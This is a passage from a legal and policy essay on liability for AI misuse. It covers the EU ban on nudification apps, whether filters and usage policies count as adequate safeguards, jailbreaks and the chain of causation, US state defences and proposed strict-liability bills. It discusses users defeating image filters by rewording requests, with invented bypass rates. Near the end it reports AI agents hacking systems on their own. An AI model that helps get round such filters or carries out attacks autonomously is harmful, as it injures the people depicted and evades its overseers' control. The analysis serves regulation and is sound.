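Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but under the recital, safeguards that sufficiently reduce it are also enough. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but can't override its articles, so a strict judge could hold that a filter that regularly fails isn't reliable, however much it reduces the total. The more lenient reading fits better with the lawmakers' own justification for the ban. They called its limits on free expression and business proportionate partly because it requires only reasonable and adequate measures for systems that aren't meant to make such material.

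Because the list includes usage restrictions, a provider might argue that a written policy is enough. The wording gives this argument some support, because the ban applies to systems without adequate "technical safety measures and other safeguards". A lawyer could read this to mean that either kind is enough, and a policy is arguably one of the "other safeguards".

But this reading doesn't help the provider much, because the safeguards still have to prevent the material reliably. The most foreseeable misuse of an image editor is by someone who ignores the rules, and the provider can't show that its policy reduces breaches, because it has no way to count them. A policy alone is also well below the state of the art when large companies already filter prompts and finished pictures. "Usage restrictions" may also refer to limits that the software enforces, such as refusing to edit photographs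 of real people.

A contract could do more to prevent misuse where the users are few and easy to identify. Suppose a company sells an anatomical imaging tool to 20 hospitals, each of which names the doctors who may use it and logs every picture. A doctor who misused the tool could lose their career, so the rules would probably deter most misuse. But the logs and the restricted access are technical measures, and the contract works largely because of them. A policy alone almost certainly fails the test for an app that anyone can open with an email address.

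### Three invented providers

Imagine three companies that each offer a general photo editor in the EU. All three models can draw naked bodies, but none of the companies advertises this. A tester sends each app photographs of volunteers with 1,000 direct requests for nudes, then with 1,000 requests that an ordinary user might try after a refusal. The figures are invented.

| | Terms-only provider | Weak-filter provider | Layered provider |
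|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | A usage policy and a consent tick box | A policy and a filter that blocks certain words | A policy, input and output classifiers, account monitoring and a reporting channel |
| Direct requests that produce a nude | 950 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 2 of 1,000 |
| Reworded requests that produce a nude | 950 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 15 of 1,000 |
| Time to repair a reported bypass | No repair | Six weeks | Two days |

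The terms-only provider breaches the ban. Nudes are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its app, users need no technical skill to get them, and the only barrier is a tick box. The provider can argue that each user promised they had consent, but it cannot tell whether that is true.

Real services work similarly, although many advertise nudity openly and so also fall under the intended-purpose rule. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most visited "nudifier" sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main precaution seemed to be tick boxes and pop-up warnings about consent. Ten sites were tested with a photorealistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began to undress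 it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The test doesn't prove a breach, because the ban protects only identifiable people. A site could in theory check consent for real faces, but Mantzarlis found no clear sign that the sites could prevent non-consensual images.

The weak filter stops 99% of direct requests, which its provider will cite in its defence, but 60% of reworded requests succeed, and a user who meets a refusal will naturally try other words. Recital 12 requires the provider to allow for such foreseeable circumvention. The provider also took six weeks to fix a reported bypass. The ban probably covers its app, even though the company paid for a filter and may have believed that it worked. Legal protection therefore depends more on results than on effort, which is harsh on a small company that bought a poor product in good faith. The company could argue that larger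 competitors have imperfect filters too, and Koever notes that people can get around the prompt blocks at OpenAI and Google. That defence fails if those companies' filters stop most of the reworded requests that this one lets through.

The layered provider probably complies. It uses several of the measures in the recital, its failure rate is 1.5% even for reworded requests, and it fixes the failures people report. If a user discovered a new wording and posted it online, and others made 300 nude pictures of real people before the provider fixed the bypass two days later, the provider would probably still be within the law and pay no fine. If it had left the same bypass open for six weeks, it could have lost its protection even with the same test results.

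This position leaves the 300 people in those pictures with little recourse under the ban itself. They can still sue over their privacy or their image, because the regulation leaves their rights under national law intact. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* explains that individuals can complain to an authority or enforce the ban directly in court, but neither route helps them against a provider that didn't breach the ban. A supporter of the position would answer that far more people would have been harmed if the provider had seen no reason to build its safeguards.

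### The missing pass mark

Neither the article nor the recital specifies how effective a safeguard must be, so nobody knows what is good enough. At the layered provider's 1.5% failure rate, which looks impressive in a test of 1,000 requests, a million such attempts a year would produce 15,000 nude pictures of people who never agreed to them. An authority that investigates after a scandal may find it hard to call any filter adequate. A cautious provider could block every picture that shows bare skin, including lawful ones, while a bolder one could launch a weak filter and hope that no authority investigates.

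A company that guesses wrong can face a large fine. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the maximum for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A nudifier site with a turnover of €2 million would owe at most €140,000, which is less than its average monthly turnover, so an order to leave the market is a much greater threat to it than the fine.

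Supporters reply that the law often starts with an open standard and fills it in later. Negligence law, for example, has never defined reasonable care numerically. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 makes a company liable for bribes that people pay on its behalf unless it proves that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent them, and the government publishes guidance on what those are. Shultz and colleagues want to apply this "failure to prevent" model to app stores, payment companies and web hosts that serve nudifiers. The Act shows that companies can operate under a standard as open as "adequate". But image filters, unlike procedures against bribery, face thousands of strangers who test them every day and share what they learn, so filters probably need more frequent guidance.

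The AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on prohibited practices, but the European Commission (2025) wrote the first set before the ban on intimate material existed. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on the new ban, which are open for comments until 8 January 2027, so providers had to comply before they had final guidance. The final version could make the test much more predictable, for instance by listing the kinds of attack that a safeguard should withstand. However, the European Commission acknowledges that such guidelines aren't binding and that the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the law means.

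Technical standards are a weaker answer for now. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an official European standard can be presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers. But the standards that the new regulation requires the Commission to request concern high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices, and not the ban. A provider that met a future standard for image filters would have useful evidence that its safeguards matched the state of the art, but it would not be presumed to comply with the ban.

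Providers would probably learn the most from decisions in real cases. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large platforms, so it will handle many of the best-known services. It can make a company's promises binding. If it accepted a provider's promise to fix reported bypasses within two days, other companies would have a concrete figure to work with.

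National authorities supervise most of the rest, including many small apps, and some are better prepared than others. Germany gave the job to its Federal Network Agency, which according to Koever received more than 40 new posts. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban, as The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports. Until those countries have working authorities, they will produce few decisions from which providers could learn which safeguards are adequate, and careless providers will face little risk of enforcement there.

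## The case for protecting providers that publish and follow policies

Supporters of policy-based protection want the law to require only what a provider can know before it launches an AI system. A provider can check that it has published its rules, assigned staff to enforce them and kept records of its testing. It can be much less sure that a regulator will find its filter adequate, because the EU ban doesn't specify how effective a filter must be. Supporters disagree about how much the law should require. Some would hold the user alone responsible, others would protect a provider that documents a safety programme, and the most demanding proposal also requires an outside body to certify the programme.

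They also point out that much misuse looks exactly like ordinary use. Accountants routinely send polite emails telling a customer that a supplier's bank details have changed, and so do fraudsters, so either might ask a chatbot to write one. If 10 of every 10,000 such requests are fraudulent and nothing in the requests shows which, a filter can block those 10 only by also refusing the 9,990 honest ones. The provider may still learn of the fraud from a victim and close the account, so a rule against fraud and a team that investigates reports may be the best it can do. This reasoning is much weaker for the man in the opening case, because a request to undress a woman in a photograph is itself suspicious.

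### Holding only the user responsible

The Trump administration's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to stop states from acting to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The recommendation has no conditions, so a provider with no filter and no policy would get the same protection as a careful one. The administration's main reason is predictability. It wants one national standard in place of "fifty discordant ones", and it warns Congress against open-ended liability.

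The same document would let states enforce their general laws against AI developers, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. It is unclear which part would prevail in a dispute. If a state sued an image app under its consumer protection law for ignoring nude edits, the state would call this ordinary enforcement, and the provider would say the state was penalising it for its users' crimes. The law firm Alston & Bird also finds it unclear what the sentence on third parties would pre-empt. "Penalize" describes a fine better than damages, so the colleague's negligence claim might survive.

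Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, expects the wording to affect state legislatures before it affects courts. A narrow duty, such as California's requirement that companion chatbots have a protocol for users in crisis, would probably survive. A duty to monitor use continuously and adapt safeguards as users change tactics would be easier to challenge, since a developer could argue that the state was really punishing it for what users did. Those broader duties matter most against people who keep rewording their requests.

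The recommendation has no legal force for now. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes the framework as nonbinding, and Congress had not enacted the rule by early December 2026.

Some providers may hope that Section 230 already gives them this protection. Congress passed it in 1996, partly to help the internet economy grow and partly, as Chaudhry explains in *AI and digital governance*, to encourage platforms to deal with illegal content. The law doesn't treat a platform as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider", and a platform doesn't lose this protection by moderating in good faith. If the man posts his picture on a social network, the colleague generally can't sue the network as the picture's publisher.

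Section 230 may not protect the provider of the app that made the picture. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The man supplied the photograph and the instruction, but the model supplied the naked body. If that makes the app's provider partly responsible for the picture, the picture did not come from "another" content provider and Section 230 doesn't apply. A provider could argue that its model only carries out instructions, as a word processor does. That argument is stronger when a user asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in his own libellous letter than when the model invents most of the result.

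According to Tran, no one had materially raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text by April 2026. When OpenAI was sued for defamation over a false story about embezzlement, it won on ordinary defamation grounds. Tran suspects that AI companies avoid raising Section 230 because a court might rule that their models' outputs aren't speech, which could also take away their free-speech defences.

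The law can hold users responsible without giving providers immunity. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes new offences for users who knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails, but would keep developers liable for public harm and systemic risks. The man could then be prosecuted for getting around the filter, and the colleague could still sue the company that built it.

### Jailbreaks and the chain of causation

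A provider sued for negligence can also argue, without any new statute, that the user is responsible because the jailbreak broke the chain of causation. Courts sometimes accept such arguments. If a builder carelessly leaves a hammer on a wall and a passer-by uses it to attack someone, the builder has a good argument that the attacker alone caused the injury.

American courts are much less willing to let a defendant blame someone else's wrongdoing when the defendant's job was to guard against it. A security company that leaves a warehouse unlocked can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. An image filter exists to stop people who want forbidden pictures, so its provider is more like the security company than the builder.

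*The AI Criminal Mastermind* counts only sophisticated jailbreaks as grounds for blaming the user. Without that limit, a provider could block only the word "nude", call every synonym a jailbreak and blame the user each time. A weak filter could then protect the provider in court better than a strong one.

Suppose a security researcher spends three weeks writing a program that tries 200,000 strings of odd characters until one defeats the filter. A provider that had tested its filter against every known attack could fairly say it had no reasonable way to prevent this one. But if the researcher posts the string online, anyone can paste it into the app the next day without any skill, even though the attack is as sophisticated as before. It seems better to ask what the provider knew and how long it had to respond than how sophisticated the attack was, because the provider's excuse is strong on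 the first day but poor after a month.

A usage policy adds little to this defence, because a user can break a written rule without a sophisticated attack. A provider that relies on causation will therefore usually have to show that it had decent technical safeguards as well.

### State defences for documented programmes

Utah, Texas and Illinois have all considered defences that depend partly on what a company writes down, but the conditions differ a great deal.

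Utah's law concerns chatbots that offer something like therapy. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), also called HB 452 and in effect since 7 May 2025, a supplier has an affirmative defence if it proves four things:

- it created, maintained and implemented a written policy with the required contents
- it keeps documentation on the underlying models, training data, privacy compliance, handling of user data and continuing safety work
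- it filed the policy with the state's Division of Professional Licensing
- it complied with everything in that policy at the time of the alleged violation

The policy must describe fifteen procedures. For example, licensed therapists must take part in development, and the supplier must test the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards to ensure that it poses no greater risk to a user than a human therapist would. The supplier must also have a way to respond in real time when someone is in acute physical danger. The defence therefore requires a good deal of technical work as well as a policy.

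Under the last condition, a company that promises monthly tests and skips the one in March may lose the defence for a violation that month, even if the missing test had nothing to do with the harm. A lawyer would therefore advise it to promise less, such as quarterly tests. The fifteen required topics limit how much a company can weaken its policy, but it can still promise less frequent tests because the statute doesn't define "regularly".

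HB 452's defence is also narrow. It applies only to allegations of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under Utah's rules for licensed occupations. It doesn't block a family's negligence claim, and the state can still fine a supplier up to $2,500 for each breach of the law's separate rules on privacy, advertising and disclosure.

Texas requires much less. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), as amended by HB 149 effective 1 January 2026, bars courts from holding a defendant liable under the state's AI law if "another person" used the defendant's system in a prohibited way. The provider needs no policy, filter or audit for this defence.

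A separate defence rewards companies that look for their own violations. It covers violations that a company discovers through feedback, through adversarial testing or by following a state agency's guidelines. It also covers violations found through an internal review, but only if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the one for generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Adopting such a framework is not enough by itself, because the company must also have found the violation through its review.

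These defences matter less than they seem to, because the Texas law prohibits so little. Its rule on sexual deepfakes covers only systems developed or distributed with the "sole intent" of producing or distributing unlawful material. A general photo editor has other purposes, so its provider wouldn't break the rule even without a filter. Only the attorney general can bring a case, the court presumes that the company took reasonable care, and the company has 60 days after a warning to fix the problem. If it does nothing, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one. The colleague can't sue under this law, but its defences don't apply if she sues under ordinary tort law.

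The Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have covered those ordinary claims. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations or more than $100 million of computing. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report summarising its risk assessments. It could redact trade secrets from both documents. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements for such models or by letting a federal agency test its models.

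The developer would have to explain in the protocol how it judges whether its precautions work, but the bill sets no minimum standard for them. The bill also makes protection depend only on following the protocol before release, although most misuse by customers happens afterwards. A developer could promise to monitor its users, launch the model, stop monitoring and still argue that it had met the condition.

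A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by the model without meaningful human intervention. Oddly, this threshold could give a developer more protection when more people are hurt. If a user made a chemical weapon with a model's help and seriously injured 99 people, all of them could sue the developer for negligence. If he injured one more, the developer could be immune from every claim. Ball's fallback for the gravest harms does the opposite, weakening protection above a threshold. A supporter of the Illinois bill could reply that only enormous claims threaten to bankrupt a developer, but the harms behind those claims are also the ones a developer should try hardest to prevent.

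OpenAI told Quartz (2026) that it backed SB 3444 because such bills focus on reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was weak and unlikely to pass. It missed several committee deadlines, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Illinois has since enacted a different law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires yearly third-party audits. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to the Daily Herald.

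Supporters often argue that such rules help small firms. A company with five employees can adopt a published framework and keep good records, but it can't test its filters as thoroughly as OpenAI does. If the law compares its safeguards with the state of the art, the company may never meet the standard. This worry is reasonable, though a small firm can sometimes buy a filter or use the one that comes with a larger company's model. The three state examples also differ in how much they help small firms. Texas's defence costs nothing, Utah's requires therapists and repeated testing, and the Illinois bill covers only developers of models that are very expensive to train.

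### Ball's certification scheme

A company that writes its own policy can make it easy to follow. Ball's 2025 proposal deals with this problem by having somebody else write the standard:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private standard-setting bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. Each body publishes standards for safety and security, and a developer that wants protection chooses which body to apply to.
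3. A developer that meets the standards gets the conditional immunity from tort claims over misuse, and the body audits it once a year.
4. The body can revoke the protection of a developer that stops complying.
5. The commission audits the bodies and periodically renews their licences. It can revoke the licence of one that was itself negligent, for instance by ignoring a developer's violations.

Ball wants several bodies to compete, so that they can try different methods and keep their costs down. But developers might all choose the most lenient one. To discourage this, every developer certified by a body would lose its immunity if the commission revoked that body's licence. Suppose companies A and B use the same lax body, and B's model causes a disaster that a proper audit would have prevented. A could lose its protection too, so it has a reason to avoid lax bodies.

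Ball calls this a blunt instrument. It may be too blunt to use, because a commission would hesitate to strip half the industry of its protection over one company's failure. The bodies will also need experts, many of whom will come from the companies the bodies audit. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background.

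The main reason for the scheme is that Ball doesn't want judges and juries to decide, case by case, which precautions are good enough. They have no particular expertise in AI, and the facts they see depend on who happens to sue. A jury in the opening case would hear a lot about the fourth wording, which worked, and perhaps very little about the millions of requests that the filter blocked. One bad verdict could push every provider towards a precaution that makes little sense elsewhere. Ball concedes that judge-made law has the advantage of adapting to harms that have happened instead of ones that legislators imagine.

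Foreseeability is another difficulty, because people can use general intelligence for almost anything, and Ball therefore doubts that any misuse of it would count as unforeseeable. Ball imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives them human intelligence, and asks whether the person who sells the water should pay for everything the drinkers do. The story is a good argument against liability for *all* misuse, but it doesn't settle the colleague's case, because nude edits were a specific and well-known misuse of image tools after the Grok episode.

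Ball also worries that plaintiffs will sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup sold mainly to Westerners, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business had harmed someone by using Manus, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, even if it had played only a small part.

The history of American tort law gives this concern some support. By the 1980s, uncertainty about liability had made insurance unaffordable or unavailable for many vaccine makers, day-care providers and towns. Ball cites estimates that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. But that scheme pays victims without a tort trial, whereas Ball's would take away the claims of people harmed by AI misuse against the provider without creating a fund to compensate them. The comparison would be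 fair only if certified developers paid into such a fund.

The proposal also handles intimate images poorly. Ball wants the private bodies to focus on physical injury and property loss, yet the immunity would cover all tort claims over misuse. A provider could earn its certificate with excellent protection against cyberattacks, and the colleague would then lose her claim even though nobody had checked the nudity filter. A legislature could fix this by limiting the immunity to the kinds of harm the body tested for.

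### The repeat-infringer rule in copyright law

Since 1998, American copyright law has offered internet companies protection in return for a policy. Under section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), they can avoid damages when their users infringe copyright. The section covers companies that provide internet access, store temporary copies, host users' material or link to it. To qualify, they don't have to monitor their users, but under section 512(i) they must have "adopted and reasonably implemented" a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances.

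A 2014 lawsuit tested how much those words require. The music publisher BMG sued Cox, an internet access provider with about 4.5 million subscribers, over subscribers who shared songs illegally. Under its thirteen-strike policy, Cox ignored the first notice about a subscriber, sent warnings after the next six, and then imposed short suspensions. It considered closing the account only after the thirteenth notice, and it reset the count every six months.

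In practice, Cox was even more lenient than its policy. Until September 2012, it reopened every account that it had closed for infringement, a practice described in one internal email as "DMCA = reactivate". It then stopped reopening accounts but also nearly stopped closing them. Over the next two years or so, it issued more than 500,000 warnings and temporary suspensions and closed 21 accounts, at least 17 of which belonged to people who had paid late or used too much bandwidth. A manager kept one repeat infringer's account open because the customer paid over $400 a month. Cox also deleted millions of notices from BMG's agent without reading them.

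Judge Motz (2018), in *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Inc*, held for a federal appeals court that Cox had lost the safe harbour, because a company has not reasonably implemented a policy if it "fails to enforce the terms of its policy in any meaningful fashion". Cox had to prove that it qualified, and it couldn't show that it had ever followed through on a final warning to a subscriber. The court also rejected Cox's argument that a "repeat infringer" is only someone a court has already found liable. BMG didn't keep its $25 million verdict, however, because errors in the jury instructions required a new trial.

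The case is encouraging for anyone who wants to base protection on policies. A court can examine what a company did about the breaches it knew of, even though it can't count those the company never noticed. A judge could ask an AI provider how many users it banned after repeated attempts to make nude pictures, how many of them came back, and whether staff made exceptions for customers who paid well. But the test depends on victims sending notices, and the colleague may not know which app made her picture. A provider that hears of few breaches can have a spotless enforcement record even if its filter is useless.

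The Supreme Court has since made the bargain much less important. Sony and other record companies had also sued Cox. They had sent it over 163,000 notices in two years, and in that time it closed 32 accounts for infringement. A jury awarded them $1 billion, but on 25 March 2026 the Court unanimously ruled for Cox. As Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, a service provider is now liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. The copyright owner has to show that the company encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. It is not enough to show that the company kept serving particular customers it knew were infringing.

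The Court didn't overturn the 2018 reading of section 512(i). A company with a sham policy still falls outside the safe harbour, but it may no longer need that protection. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, wrote that the new rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence", because internet access providers no longer face a realistic risk of liability for their users' infringement, whatever they do about it. The majority replied that the DMCA only creates extra defences and doesn't imply that companies would be liable without them. That is a fair reading of the statute, but Sotomayor is right about the incentive, because few companies will close a paying customer's account to gain protection from a claim they would win anyway. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* (2026), the law firm Perkins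 Coie still expects most providers to follow the DMCA as an additional layer of protection.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) expects that copyright owners will also find it generally harder to hold AI companies liable for users' infringement. In *Grokster*, a 2005 case about file-sharing software, the Supreme Court treated the lack of any filter as evidence that the makers wanted people to infringe, but only alongside other evidence. The provider of a general image generator that nobody advertises for copying therefore has a good defence to a claim of contributory infringement, even if its filter is weak and it rarely enforces its policy.

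The colleague's claim concerns negligence or a defective product rather than copyright. Ochoa also criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between a company that sells a video recorder and has no further contact with the buyer, and a service that can cut off a customer it knows is breaking the law. An image app has even more control than Cox had, because it makes each picture itself and can refuse to make the next one.

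## The case against any liability shield

When misuse causes harm despite a provider's safeguards, a liability shield leaves the loss with the victim, who had no say in the launch of the service and earns nothing from it. Opponents of shields want the provider to pay instead. The more cautious among them would keep ordinary law, under which a careful provider can still avoid liability. Supporters of strict liability would make the provider pay even if it took every reasonable precaution.

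Arnold (2023) explains in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that holding only users liable does little to prevent misuse. People who already know they are breaking the law are hard to deter with more liability. AI developers have the most control over whether these people get hold of powerful systems, but a court may decide that the user's crime broke the chain of causation, in which case the developer pays nothing.

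Victims also struggle to prove fault. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't show negligence or a defect when a few companies keep the evidence about design, training and safety to themselves. To win a negligence claim, the colleague in the opening case would need to know which attacks the provider had tested and what its engineers found. Under the strictest form of liability, she would only have to prove that the app made the picture and that the picture harmed her.

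### Who pays for the remaining harm

The negligence test that weighs a precaution's cost against the expected harm is called the Hand formula, after the American judge Learned Hand. Suppose that misuse of an image service would cause $20 million of harm a year on average if the provider had no filter. A filter costing $5 million a year would cut the harm to $6 million, and a second filter costing another $4 million would cut it to $4 million. Negligence law requires the first filter but not the second, which costs more than the $2 million of harm it prevents.

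The table shows who bears the costs under each rule, assuming that users can't pay and that every victim with a valid claim recovers the full loss.

| Rule | Provider's yearly cost | Victims' yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $5 million | $6 million |
| Safe harbour that requires the first filter | $5 million | $6 million |
| Safe harbour that requires only a written policy | The cost of the policy | $20 million |
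| Strict liability | $11 million, including $6 million in damages | Nothing |

Strict liability doesn't make the provider buy the second filter either, because buying it would raise the provider's total cost from $11 million to $13 million. This is a standard result in the economics of liability. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that under ideal conditions several liability rules lead companies to take the efficient amount of care.

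The rules do differ in how much they encourage the search for better safeguards. Engineers might, for example, be able to invent a replacement for the second filter that costs $1 million a year and cuts the remaining harm from $6 million to $3 million. A strictly liable provider would save $2 million a year by using it, so it has a good reason to fund the research. Under negligence, the provider doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so the invention would save it nothing. Courts would also expect the provider to use such a cheap filter once it existed, which would add $1 million a year to its costs. A victim could argue that the provider should have done the research, but would struggle to prove that it would have succeeded. Under a safe harbour, the provider has little reason to look for a better filter until the body that sets the conditions demands more.

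The rules also affect how large the service becomes. Trout distinguishes the level of care, such as how cautiously someone drives each mile, from the level of activity, such as how many miles they drive. Doubling the service might earn the provider another $4 million after the cost of filters, but lead to another $6 million of harm from misuse. Under negligence or a safe harbour, the provider would expand because victims bear the extra harm. Under strict liability, it would not expand because it would have to pay for that harm and would lose $2 million.

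### Strict liability for catastrophes

American law already applies strict liability to activities that remain very dangerous even when done carefully. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that the law should treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the companies' own reports that their models are getting better at hacking and have imperfect guardrails. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from either. Judges and juries would no longer have to work out from the latest research what reasonable care requires.

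This doctrine fits the colleague's case poorly. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied it to risks of physical injury and property damage, and that extending it to financial loss or stolen data would be uncertain. A fake nude resembles those physical harms even less.

Most proposals of this kind therefore concentrate on the gravest harms. Arnold recommends strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute has written a model bill, a text for legislators to adopt, that would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models caused any of the following in one event or within 12 months:

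- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion of property damage

The institute's bill has thresholds for model size and harm similar to those in Illinois's SB 3444, but it imposes liability where the Illinois bill would have limited it. If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon that killed 150 people, the Illinois bill could have protected a developer that followed its own published protocol, whereas the institute's bill would make the developer pay even if it had followed the protocol. Both bills change the liability rules at 100 deaths, but the institute's version at least gives developers more reason to prevent the largest disasters.

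It would also make a developer that releases a model's weights liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by altered versions. Arnold suggests considering strict liability for open weights too, and points out that if the law punished companies only when criminals stole their weights, a company could avoid liability by publishing the weights itself.

### The AI LEAD Act

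Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 that would do more for the colleague. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) gives the sponsors' main argument, that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child and should be able to sue an AI company too. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let victims sue a developer in federal court on any of four grounds:

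- The developer designed the system carelessly.
- It gave inadequate instructions or warnings.
- The system broke an express promise about what it would do.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

The developer would be strictly liable on the fourth ground, even if it had "exercised all possible care". The bill also covers reputational injury and emotional distress, which ordinary negligence law covers less reliably.

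But the colleague would still have to prove a defect. When a victim alleges careless design, the bill requires proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the existing design was manifestly unreasonable. The bill doesn't define a defect for the fourth ground. Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* that American law since 1998 has tended to judge product designs by weighing risks against benefits, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. If courts used that test, the provider in the worked example could install the first filter and owe nothing for the remaining $6 million, but it would owe the full amount if they treated every forbidden picture as the result of a defect.

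The bill contains no safe harbour. In claims about design or warnings, a system that breaks an applicable safety rule counts as defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses, but complying with the rule is only evidence in the developer's favour.

The user can be liable too. Unlike EU law, the bill counts private users as deployers, and a deployer who intentionally misuses a system, contrary to its intended use, is liable for the resulting harm as a developer would be. The man and the provider could both owe the colleague money. However, the bill makes each liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", so the provider would argue that he caused most of it. If the colleague couldn't recover from the provider because it was insolvent or outside the court's reach, an employer that ran the tool for its staff might have to pay instead.

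Developers of open-weight models would have limited protection. The bill exempts them from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, unless they authorised the modification or could reasonably have anticipated it. Users remove safeguards from open models so often that developers would struggle to argue they couldn't have anticipated it.

The AI LEAD Act would also make it much harder for providers to limit their liability by contract. It would ban terms that waive a person's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm the bill covers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary confirms that the ban applies to both consumer terms and contracts between companies. A $200 cap on liability would probably fail if a user suffered a serious loss, and a clause that forces users into private arbitration might fail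 too.

Indemnities are a harder case because they only shift the provider's cost to someone else after the victim has been paid, perhaps to a small business that built an app on the provider's model. The Future of Life Institute's bill would void contracts that require others to indemnify a frontier developer, but the AI LEAD Act doesn't expressly do so. Arnold wants Congress to limit these indemnities because small companies often can't prevent the harm or afford to pay for it.

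The bill is still with the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* page. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) criticises its opening findings, which appear to treat the allegations in chatbot lawsuits as established even though no court had yet found a company liable.

Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a Senate discussion draft that would combine negligence, strict liability and warranty claims with limits on state AI regulation. A New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers strictly liable, according to The National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

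### The September 2026 Senate hearing

On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley discussed who should be liable for cyberattacks by AI agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to make both developers and users liable for misuse. But much of the hearing concerned agents that had attacked computer systems on their own, as in the Hugging Face incident. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described a clearer example of misuse, in which a model guided attackers into a water facility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 attacks on its login credentials.

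Hawley argued that AI agents are products and that people who make them recklessly should pay for the damage, as reported in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness is usually harder to prove than negligence, so this standard alone would protect many careless companies. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm went further and proposed strict liability for developers and deployers, but only for serious physical injury or death connected with an AI cyber incident. He also proposed letting victims of AI cyberattacks sue under the main federal law against hacking. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the panel were more worried about falling behind China.

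Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to 葉, it would make a developer liable for hacking by its agents if the developer knew or should have known that the agents could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Reasonable safeguards would therefore protect a developer from liability, so the bill is closer to a shield for developers with good safeguards than to strict liability. Trahan's CLAIM Act, which Wu describes as draft legislation, also concerns harm by agents. Neither proposal is law.

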